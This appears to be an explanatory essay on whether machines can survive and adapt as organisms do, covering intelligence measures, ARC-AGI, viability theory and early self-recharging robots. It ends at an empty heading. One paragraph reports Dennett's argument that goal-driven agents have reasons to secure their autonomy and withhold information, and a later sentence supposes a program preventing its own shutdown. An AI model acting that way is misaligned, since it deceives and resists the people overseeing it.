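# Can machines survive and adapt as living things do?

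## What the claim says

Living things find energy, repair damage, learn and cope with surprises, mostly on their own. According to a long-standing claim about artificial intelligence (AI), machines lack this general-purpose survival capacity, the ability to keep themselves going across many environments, including unforeseen ones, without outside help. On this view, each machine handles a limited set of problems and fails outside it. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all argued about the claim, but they have often interpreted it differently.

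Israel's first Covid-19 lockdown, in the spring of 2020, was a small test of this capacity for Tel Aviv's hooded crows. Many of them live on what people leave behind in the city's Yarkon Park, and the lockdown closed the parks to visitors. Sun, Hassin and colleagues (2024), in *Species and habitat specific changes in bird activity in an urban environment*, had 17 sound recorders running across 1.3 square kilometres of the city at the time. Human activity fell by 31% in the parks and rose by 49% in residential areas. The crows' calls in the park fell by about half, according to *Bye Bye Birdie*, Tel Aviv University's public account of the study. Sun and colleagues concluded that the birds had "probably" moved to where the people now were. The recorders captured only calls, so the move to new food is an inference. It is plausible because most corvids (crows, ravens and their relatives) eat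 many foods, live in many habitats and change their behaviour readily, according to the literature review *Corvids in Urban Environments*.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, but Shevlin, Vold and colleagues point out in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) that it cannot apply what it learned to anything else. It could not make one legal move in draughts, a far simpler game. AlphaGo is a narrow system, meaning that it is competent only at the kind of task it was made for.

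The comparison between the crows and AlphaGo mixes up how many kinds of problem a system can handle with whether failing to handle them harms the system itself. Crows also have a limited range, since they changed where they fed but were still foraging, and they can't play Go. They differ from AlphaGo more clearly in what happens when they fail, because a crow that finds no food dies, while AlphaGo loses nothing by failing at draughts.

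### Three statements that come apart

People who make the claim may be asserting any or all of the following:

- Machines solve only limited subsets of problems.
- Machines lack particular capacities that living things have, such as language and open-ended adaptation (producing new behaviour indefinitely, with no fixed final target).
- General intelligence requires a body.

The observation that machines solve limited subsets of problems describes the machines of a given year and can go out of date. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, gives a current version of it, arguing that engineers build AI systems to do certain tasks well and not to adapt, so the systems fail in conditions that their training did not cover. Page adds that they generalise poorly from one domain to another, but cites works from 2020 and 2023, which are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.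 Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* takes the opposite view, that today's AI is already general. On this account, people began to speak of "narrow" AI when they applied the label "AI" to programs that only played chess or only read handwriting, and current systems plainly do more than that. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison, since a system that can translate, write code and discuss law looks general next to a chess program but may not look general next to an animal that must survive a winter nobody prepared it for.

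The missing capacities listed in the statement each need their own evidence. In Page's theory, anything adaptive, even an amoeba, must perform six computations. It must match its effort to the demand, pick out the inputs that matter, judge what is good or bad for its own continuation, keep track of where it is, distinguish itself from its surroundings, and adjust to what it meets. Page reads some familiar faults of AI systems, such as stating invented facts or losing old skills while learning new ones, as signs that these computations are absent. Page concedes that each fault also has an ordinary engineering explanation, so these faults do not prove the theory. Language is an odd item on the statement's list, because crows and amoebae survive without anything like human language. A machine's lack of language would not by itself show that it lacks the capacity to survive.

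The claim is that general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, requires a body. No survey of existing machines could establish this, and a single bodiless system with general intelligence would refute it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a milder claim at a workshop there, which *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarizes. She called it a fallacy to treat learning and intelligence as happening only in the brain. Human learning depends heavily on interacting with the world, and she doubted that a machine could extract common sense from data without much of the same interaction.

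Requiring a body would not rule out machines, because robots have bodies. Ruling out robots too takes a stronger premise, and Jaeger (2023) offers several. Living systems are autopoietic, meaning they manufacture themselves, and Jaeger argues that this is why they can set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its target from outside. An organism has no separation between its symbolic and physical sides, while a computer isolates software from hardware as far as possible. Organisms also live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. A robot that runs a program does not meet the first two conditions, even if it walks well.

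*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) starts from much the same facts as Jaeger but reaches a different conclusion. Organisms evolved under pressure to sustain themselves on limited resources, and AI systems did not. Yet the paper argues that if intelligence means flexible problem-solving, nothing rules out machines in advance, and some AI systems and robots can already qualify. More test results would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether intelligence depends only on what a system can do or also on how the system came to be and what maintains it.

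### What counts as surviving

"Survival" is equally ambiguous. Most often it means that an individual stays in working order, as when an animal keeps its temperature within limits or a robot keeps charge in its battery. A mule can do this for decades and leave no offspring. Page makes the same distinction, noting that reproduction is necessary for a species to last but not for an individual to persist.

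Biologists who study extinction look at the survival of lineages. Ducatez (2020), working with three colleagues, collected more than 3,800 published reports of birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways. For example, a carrion crow in Spain specialised in stealing food from starlings at a dump, and cormorants in New Zealand timed their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers confused the fish. Across 8,641 species, those with at least one such report had a lower risk of extinction, even after the team allowed for how much attention ornithologists had paid to each species. This pattern held for threats from habitat destruction but not from invasive species or overexploitation, which makes sense because a new way of feeding does little for a bird that people are hunting. So even among animals, flexible behaviour protects a lineage from only some dangers. The finding is also a correlation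 between species and does not show that any individual bird lived longer because it innovated.

For software, survival can also mean persisting just long enough to finish a task. A program that needs a week to do its work will not finish if someone switches it off after two days. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued at the Santa Fe workshop that agents have instrumental reasons to secure their own autonomy and withhold information, almost whatever their goals are, and he thought this a good reason not to build artificial agents. He based this argument on what follows from having goals, not on an experiment. It also concerns only a limited kind of survival, since the agent no longer needs to persist once the task ends.

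The claim is about the capacity to survive, which is separate from the wish to survive. A shipwrecked sailor may want to live but be unable to. A bacterium is extremely good at staying alive, though few people would say it wants anything. The capacity and the wish can also be separate in machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger has a little of the capacity, and we don't need to assume it has a wish to survive. A program might act to prevent its own shutdown but still depend on people for all its power.

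Page and Jaeger would both resist completely separating the capacity to survive and adapt from having a stake in continuing to exist. Page holds that an adaptive system must value things by how they affect its own persistence; a system that takes its values from its designers can follow human preferences well and still not do this. Jaeger holds that a system's own goals come from making itself. If either is right, a machine could not have the full capacity without such a stake, though neither view requires the stake to be a conscious wish.

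### Models, agents and robots

The word "machine" covers at least three things in this debate, and they stand in quite different relations to survival.

An algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over very many examples until its outputs improve. The result is a trained model, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. A model can pick up a new word or procedure from that text, but, as Page stresses, it loses this when the window clears, and the underlying model is unchanged.

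If surviving means staying in working order, a model by itself has to do almost nothing to survive. It is a file, so it does not wear out, and it lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy and pays for the computer that runs it.

A software agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Persistence becomes meaningful here because the agent has to keep its plan from one step to the next. According to Page, the system reconstructs its situation at each step from the text in its context window, stored intermediate results or an external memory, such as notes it wrote earlier. Page thinks agents lose track of long jobs because they rely on this patchwork.

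A robot has sensors, motors and a store of energy. Its battery runs down and its joints wear, so survival in the everyday sense applies to it literally, as it does to a crow. The categories of robot and language model overlap, since a robot may use a language model as one of its controllers. But we can often learn little about one kind of machine from evidence about another. A language model passing a law exam, for example, is no evidence that a robot can replace its own gearbox.

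### From checkers to the 2019 assessment

Much of the debate rests on an observation that the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988, before any of these systems existed. He wrote that it was fairly easy to bring computers up to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers (draughts), but very hard, perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Millhouse and colleagues quoted it in 2021 and judged that the asymmetry had held up surprisingly well, despite considerable progress on perception and movement.

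Part of their explanation comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who observed that people think a task needs more intelligence when it takes them more effort, so calculus seems harder than riding a bicycle. Mitchell concluded that forecasters cannot assume a better chess program is a step towards general intelligence, because the two may differ in kind. Moravec's remark is relevant to survival because a foraging animal depends on the skills he found hard to build. But the remark does not cover energy, repair or goals, so a robot could master those skills and still need regular maintenance by a technician.

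By 2019 the comparison had shifted from infants to animals. Shevlin and colleagues, a group at Cambridge and Imperial College London, argued that the most ingenious artificial systems still fell far short of the general intelligence of many animals. They pointed to social learning in bees, long-range navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in corvids. They were impressed by the animals' versatility, the use of one set of mental resources on many different tasks. They were also launching a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, to test artificial agents on problems from animal cognition research.

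They still saw no reason why an artificial system could not, in principle, have general intelligence, since many complex biological systems have it. They left open whether this would take radically new ideas. They thought bigger networks with more computing power might be enough, particularly if animal minds turn out to run largely on learned associations. They expected the next decade to be crucial in deciding this. If adjustments to existing methods produced flexible and robust behaviour like that of animals, the gap might narrow; if not, researchers would have to look to neuroscience for new approaches.

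Several of their examples are out of date. AlphaGo is still narrow, but it no longer represents AI in general. They dismissed success on Winograd schemas, puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because the successful programs used techniques that didn't help with other problems. A general language model now solves most of these puzzles without specialized techniques. They considered learning from a handful of examples a daunting research problem, and illustrated it with image classifiers. Users of language models now rely on this kind of learning daily when they paste a few examples into the context window, although the model loses what it learned when the window is cleared. Siri and Alexa, their examples of digital assistants, seem limited compared with agents that write and run their own code.

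Shevlin and colleagues thought that researchers could overcome catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one, by locking the most important weights in place. Seven years later, Page still counts forgetting among AI's persistent faults and says such methods only limit it.

The 2019 paper also set a weaker requirement than survival, that machines achieve goals in varied surroundings. It mentioned vehicles that can keep operating without human input as one benefit of success. A system could fully meet this standard of versatility while people still supplied its power, replaced its parts and decided what it was for.

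## How wide a range of problems machines can handle

Whether a machine is versatile depends on which problems count and how much each one matters. Two exact definitions handle this differently, so the same machine can look general on one and narrow on the other. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter add up how well an agent performs across environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for.

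### Adding up performance across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with definitions of intelligence by psychologists. Most of these described an individual dealing with surroundings it could not fully know in advance, and included some idea of success. Legg and Hutter condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote that as a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

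Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has observed, done and received so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the same history. A reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, much as a treat does for a dog.
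- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

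There are infinitely many environments, so the sum can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on this measure.

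IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to tasks that shorter programs can describe. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it counts for little, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on other tasks. Legg and Hutter concluded that a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of the actions that have brought rewards after each observation, would score higher. They also pointed out that if someone changed the rules of chess, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

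However, the measure does not always favour the generalist. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist is perfect in the simplest one and useless in the others, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 0 | 0.6 |
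| Total with these weights | | 0.25 | about 0.17 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The generalist wins under equal weights, but under Legg and Hutter's weights it would need to score about 0.89 in every environment to overtake the specialist. If the specialist's one skill were instead in the 10-bit environment, as Deep Blue's is in a complicated game, the specialist's total under Legg and Hutter's weights would drop to about 0.001. The full measure has many more than three environments, which gives a generalist many more places to score, but the ranking of two agents can still depend on the weights.

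The weights depend partly on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the programming language used to write the shortest program. Switching languages changes any environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but in the example, a shift of eight bits would be enough to swap the simplest and most complex environments and reverse the result. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching languages can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but had found no elegant way to remove it.

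*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. That objection seems especially strong for survival, because a drought is no less dangerous when it is hard to describe. It is also not straightforward to build a usable test from the definition, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

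Legg and Hutter took intelligence to mean choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, and they did not intend to measure survival. If survival or number of offspring were the standard, they remarked, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also described a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the money, until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then, so they say yes and die, while a less intelligent one may say no by luck and live. An agent could therefore score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure and still be killed by something it could not have foreseen.

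### Learning what nobody prepared it for

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to treating performance as intelligence, because engineers can raise performance by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving it more practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat top human players. Yet it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. After OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

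Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a chosen set of tasks. For each task, his formula comes down to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system had at the start that was relevant to the task, and experience is the new, relevant information it received during practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect during practice. Chollet expresses all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. He then averages over the possible courses of practice and over the tasks, weighting each task by the value someone places on it.

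As an invented example, suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 of experience and the second 0.9, their ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the second counts as half as intelligent on that task. A task with no surprises has a difficulty of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, however well the system performs.

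Chollet also argued that the simplest account of the past is not necessarily the best preparation for the future. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, false at −0.75 and true at 0.15. "True if above zero" is a very short rule that fits both, but it fails when the next point is true at −0.1. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, which shows that preparing for change can mean keeping information that has no use yet.

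Chollet distinguished several degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier labels a photograph it has never seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Surviving in unforeseen environments takes at least broad generalisation. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached that level, and that only living things were capable of extreme generalisation.

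He counted a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers had encountered it. Otherwise a success could reflect the engineer's intelligence rather than the system's, as it does when someone solves an IQ puzzle and writes the answer into a program. This standard is harder for machines to meet than a test on held-out data, but it is the relevant one for judging whether they can cope without outside help.

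Chollet's definition still requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much weight to give skill at each, and he accepted that this choice is subjective. He recommended using the range of tasks that humans can handle. He also denied that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, treats efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A doctor who learns slowly but knows a great deal is a reasonable example of what the definition leaves out, and such knowledge may matter more for survival than the speed of learning.

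### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorems, proved by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert and others, show that all possible methods of learning or searching perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Some critics have thought that this rules out general machines.

There are eight possible three-day records of sun and rain. If all eight are equally likely, after two sunny days two records remain possible, one ending in sun and one in rain. A forecaster who expects the pattern to continue is as likely to be right as one who expects it to break. The first two days carry no information about the third, so no method can use them to improve the forecast.

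Scientists commonly choose between learning methods by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the one with the fewest errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that, without an assumption about which problems are likely, they have no formal grounds for preferring this to keeping the method with the most errors, because the two policies do equally well on average over all possible problems.

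The theorems do rule out a method that beats every other method on every logically possible problem. Legg and Hutter mentioned a critic who took this to show that universal intelligence is impossible, and replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not treat all environments as equally likely. They could imagine a broader theorem that would limit every agent a computer can run, but they knew of none.

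In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all methods perform equally well across a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which outcome goes with which input always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the heights of a mountain range produces jagged noise, so a set that contains mountain ranges but no noise fails the condition. In such a set, a climber looking for the highest point can do better by following the slope than by wandering at random. Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

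Wolpert argues that the theorem still matters even though the real world has structure. Knowing that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which method suits them. A method that does better than another on some distributions of problems must do worse on the rest. Wolpert also argues that attempts to refute the theorems with the mathematics of program length simply assume a particular distribution. The same objection applies to Legg and Hutter's weights if anyone presents them as a fact about the world rather than a choice.

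This still allows for a machine that handles nearly every problem the physical world is likely to present. Like an organism, such a machine would have to suit that world, whether its designers built in the fit or the machine learned it.

### No animal is universal

Many species survive by handling a narrow range of problems. A koala eats little besides eucalyptus leaves and would starve in a forest full of food that other mammals thrive on. It survives because it faces the same problem every day in its niche and its body is good at solving it. Hooded crows eat a much wider range of foods, but they too are limited to the places and problems that suit a medium-sized bird.

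Chollet makes the same argument about people. Human bodies evolved in the East African savanna, yet they can climb Everest and swim the Channel. They would still die almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks human minds follow the same pattern. People are good at puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively helpless in four. They can find close to the shortest route between a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score lower on their measure than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is devoted to information from the human senses.

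If organisms are specialised too, solving only limited subsets of problems does not distinguish machines from them. The critics need to show that a machine's range is narrow relative to the conditions in which it has to keep going. The koala's range is wide enough while its forest lasts, and the same is arguably true of a program on a well-run server. A wider range helps with survival when conditions change. Ducatez found that birds that innovate in their feeding face a lower risk of extinction from habitat loss.

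Researchers disagree about whether competence within a niche counts as intelligence. At the Santa Fe Institute workshop that Millhouse and colleagues summarize, David Krakauer, the institute's president, included it by defining intelligence as the acquisition of rules and representations that help to solve problems. This definition lets biologists study each species on its own terms. Dennett reserved the word for knowing what to do when one doesn't know what to do. In his view, an insect larva can carry out a clever routine without grasping its purpose, but an intelligent agent can choose among many routines and notice when one is failing. A chess program already qualifies under Krakauer's definition, but Dennett's is closer to what an organism needs when its habitat changes.

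### Testing machines on unfamiliar problems

The Animal-AI Olympics used methods from animal research to test agents on this kind of novelty. Shevlin and colleagues describe a simulated world with realistic physics, in which an agent has to reach a reward. It may have to go round an obstacle, remember an object that has passed out of sight, or work out what causes what. Contestants could let their agents explore a general playground but not the test tasks. Withholding the test tasks meets Chollet's demand for novelty better than using a fixed list of known games does, and he cited the competition with approval for that reason.

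Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave some of the tasks to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the artificial agents. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were clearly better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects, and both groups did poorly with tools. Most of the agents had learned by trial and error inside the simulation, so the result is weak evidence about the general models that came later.

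Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, put language models in control of the agent. Without extra training, models that could take in images completed some of the tasks, but children outperformed them. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the study is better evidence that such models can attempt the tasks than of their current limits.

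Such different creatures and systems are hard to compare because they may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Shevlin and colleagues note that an animal may fail a test of reasoning because it cannot resist grabbing at the food, not because it cannot reason. A language model may fail because it judges distances in an image badly. They suggest replacing a single score with a profile of abilities, such as learning by association, learning from others and causal reasoning. A profile would avoid the problem of weights that affects both formal definitions, but it would not give a simple answer to which system is more general. The Animal-AI test also does not cover survival, since an agent that finds no food fails that trial but starts the next in the same condition.

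Chollet turned his definition into a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume very little knowledge and are easy for people. The second version was a response to systems that had beaten the first with large amounts of computing power, and the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on the private test set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

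A score alone doesn't capture everything Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Two systems with the same score may therefore perform very differently when resources are limited, as they are for every animal. The survey also found that methods did not carry over robustly from one version of the puzzles to the next.

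ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions, so it has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. Scores take into account how many actions a system needs compared with people. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve all of the games, while the best frontier model at release scored about 0.5%. That result doesn't cover models released since then.

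*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects to the whole approach behind ARC-AGI, on the grounds that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It adds that definitions based on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. The interactive games weaken the objection a little, because they test exploration and planning as well as abstraction, but they are still short, artificial problems that people designed and can solve.

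A wrong move in one of these games also does very little harm. Chollet acknowledged that his formula counts only information, and listed other kinds of efficiency that one might add. He called two of them, energy and risk, highly relevant to biological systems. A young animal cannot learn which snakes are venomous by being bitten many times, so the safest way to learn may be slower than the most informative one. A system could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 while experimenting in ways that would soon kill an animal.

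### Whether narrow progress leads to general intelligence

People who treat a higher score on such tests as a step towards general intelligence assume that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that any advance in one domain is a step towards competence in all of them. Melanie Mitchell listed this belief first among five fallacies about AI at the Santa Fe workshop.

The history of chess supports her. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human reasoning to play chess. Chollet observes that humans do use those abilities to play, but that machines could win without them by searching through enormous numbers of moves. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its makers had learned little beyond how to build a chess computer. People can use their general abilities to learn chess, but making a machine good at chess doesn't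 give it those abilities.

The most direct reply is that one language model can now write code, translate and discuss a photograph, all with the same network. This is close to what Shevlin and colleagues meant by general intelligence. As recently as 2021, Majeed listed a separate specialist for each of chess, Go, speech recognition, driving, protein folding and language in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, and wrote that no truly general agent existed outside theory.

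Whether this refutes Mitchell depends on whether predicting text is a narrow task. If it is, then progress on a narrow task did produce something broad, and her first fallacy is less of a fallacy than she thought. But the training seems better described as broad from the beginning, even though the instruction was simple, because text covers almost every subject and predicting it well takes some competence in law, cookery and arithmetic alike. On that description, her objection still applies to systems like Deep Blue, but it doesn't show that present models must be narrow.

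Chollet's worry that training data can raise a system's scores without making it more generally able also applies to breadth. A model that has read most of what people have written may do well on many tasks because it has met something similar before, so its breadth would be weak evidence that it can handle real novelty. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 can test this because a model cannot learn a hidden game's rules from reading alone, but success at them would not show that it could cope with every other kind of novelty. Mitchell's caution also applies, since a higher score on these games may not be progress towards surviving a winter. The two may differ as much as chess and common sense turned out to.

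## Self-maintenance in organisms and robots

Self-maintenance means keeping one's own energy, structure and working condition within the limits needed to continue. A bird does this in winter by keeping its temperature, water and energy reserves within limits despite the weather. A system must maintain itself to last long without outside help, but this is not enough for general-purpose survival, because a system can maintain itself well in one familiar place and fail to do so elsewhere.

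### Staying within limits

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), described survival in terms of essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for a system to continue. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), which builds on Ashby's work, calls the set of all states within those limits the viability region. A crow's body temperature is an essential variable, with an upper and a lower limit. Its location is not an essential variable, so the viability region doesn't restrict it, but location affects whether the crow can reach food before its reserves run out.

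A system inside the region may therefore already be doomed. A sailor adrift with one day's water is alive and may feel well, but if land is two weeks away and no rain falls, nothing the sailor does will help. *Viability Space Decomposition* distinguishes between states from which a system persists indefinitely and states that lead to its death, and treats dying as a process that takes place before the system crosses the region's boundary.

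The viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a way to compute it. The method starts with every state in which some action avoids immediate failure, and removes any action that leads outside that set. It then removes the states left with no safe action, and repeats the process until no more states are removed.

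*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses ducklings to explain a related idea, the capture basin. The ducklings can stay safely in their nest forever without effort, but on the water they drift away unless they swim. The nest's capture basin is the set of all positions from which they can still get back to it. Every position in the basin is viable, because the ducklings can return to the nest and remain there.

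*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) counts a variable as essential only if, among other requirements, the system's own actions affect it. An animal's energy reserves and the condition of its tissues qualify. A language model's weights can be damaged, but they do not qualify because the model does nothing to avoid or repair the damage.

### A robot and its charger

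A robot that draws 20 watts (W) and is 15 minutes from its charger needs 20 W × 0.25 hours = 5 watt-hours (Wh) to get back, so it must turn back when it has 5 Wh left. It needs about 3.3 Wh from ten minutes away and about 1.7 Wh from five. These values mark the edge of the charger's capture basin. A robot that is 15 minutes away with 4 Wh left will run normally for another 12 minutes, then stop three minutes short of the charger.

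A robot that returns to its charger in time is maintaining itself. Its battery charge is an essential variable, its movements affect that charge, and it can keep the battery from running flat day after day without human help.

If someone moves the charger while the robot is out, a robot that turned back with exactly 5 Wh reaches the charger's old location with a flat battery. If it turned back with 10 Wh, it arrives with 5 Wh left, enough for 15 minutes to find the charger and reach it. Each extra watt-hour of reserve adds three minutes of search time but takes three minutes of work from every trip, including those on which the charger hasn't moved.

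The extra time helps only if the robot can detect that the charger is missing, choose other places to search, and recognise a charger when it finds one. A robot that only stores the charger's coordinates may spend its 15 minutes driving back and forth over the same spot.

The rule can fail even when the charger hasn't moved. If soft ground raises the robot's draw to 30 W, 5 Wh lasts ten minutes instead of 15. If a damaged wheel halves the robot's speed and the draw stays the same, getting home takes twice as much energy. During a power cut, the charger may not work when the robot reaches it. A designer who thinks of these problems can add a rule for each so that the robot copes with them, but by Chollet's standard of novelty, the designer deserves the credit. General-purpose survival would require the robot to do something sensible when none of its rules fit, such as looking for an ordinary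 wall socket.

Someone can recharge a robot a month after its battery runs flat and set it going again, whereas a bird that has starved to death cannot be revived. But the robot can't restart itself, so its only advantage here is that it is easier to rescue.

### How a cell makes its own parts

The return rule protects a body that somebody else built, but a living cell also builds its own. Jaeger calls this autopoiesis, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s. It covers a living system's boundary as well as its other parts. The physicist Adam Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, gives the cell membrane as the classic example. The cell's metabolism, its network of chemical reactions, produces the membrane, which the cell needs to function.

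Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, describe this kind of organisation as a closure of constraints. A constraint changes how a process runs but does not itself change, at least over the time the process takes. A riverbank directs the water on any given afternoon, though it may erode over centuries. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it intact. Closure means that the constraints depend on one another for their upkeep, as they do in a simplified cell:

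- The membrane holds enzymes and raw materials close together.
- The enzymes speed up reactions that produce fatty molecules called lipids.
- The lipids replace those that the membrane has lost.

Today's membrane exists because yesterday's membrane kept the enzymes in. If any of these steps stops for long, the others fail too. The material is replaced, but the organisation stays. Frank notes that the atoms in a person's body today will not be there in a year.

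The charging robot has a loop of its own, in which its battery powers the motors that take it to the charger, and the charger refills the battery. Its gearbox and circuit board constrain that loop, but nothing in the loop produces them, and they gradually wear out. The robot could keep itself charged for years and then stop permanently because a gear had stripped.

Whether survival requires closure is less clear. Roli and colleagues hold that closure gives organisms their autonomy, and they base an argument about goals on it. But if survival only means staying in working order, closure seems too strong a requirement. A robot that replaced its own worn gears with spares could keep going without making anything, as long as the supply lasted. A group of robots that ran the mines, factories and repair shops needed to make and replace those gears could also have closure collectively, even if no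 single robot did.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

Engineers have built robots that do parts of this work, starting with energy. According to *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, a University of the West of England site, the Bristol neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. He wanted to see how much lifelike behaviour could come from very few connected parts.

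Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, described a robot with two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two nerve cells (amplifying valves) and two effectors (motors for driving and steering). In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the photocell and front wheel while the robot crept forward. A moderate light stopped the turning and sent the robot towards it at full speed. A very bright light started the turning again at half speed, so the robot veered away.

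Walter's plan for recharging used the same circuit. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers would weaken and a bright light would no longer repel the robot. It would then continue into its hutch, where a lamp shone beside the charger. The falling charge would change the robot's behaviour directly, so it needed no separate battery gauge.

It is doubtful whether the plan ever worked. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an enthusiast's study of the circuits, found no record that it did, and neither a restored tortoise nor later replicas have managed it. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland describes a BBC newsreel from about 1950 in which Elsie makes straight for her hutch, and concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get the shot. A time-exposure photograph shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch, but it can't show that a low battery sent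 her there.

The tortoises are therefore better evidence for an idea than for a working self-recharging robot. UWE describes Elmer and Elsie as rather unreliable and in frequent need of attention, and the motors in the 1951 batch also needed skilled maintenance. In notes that Holland dates to about 1960 and prints in full, Walter acknowledged that the tortoise could not reproduce or learn from experience.

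### Walking on after damage

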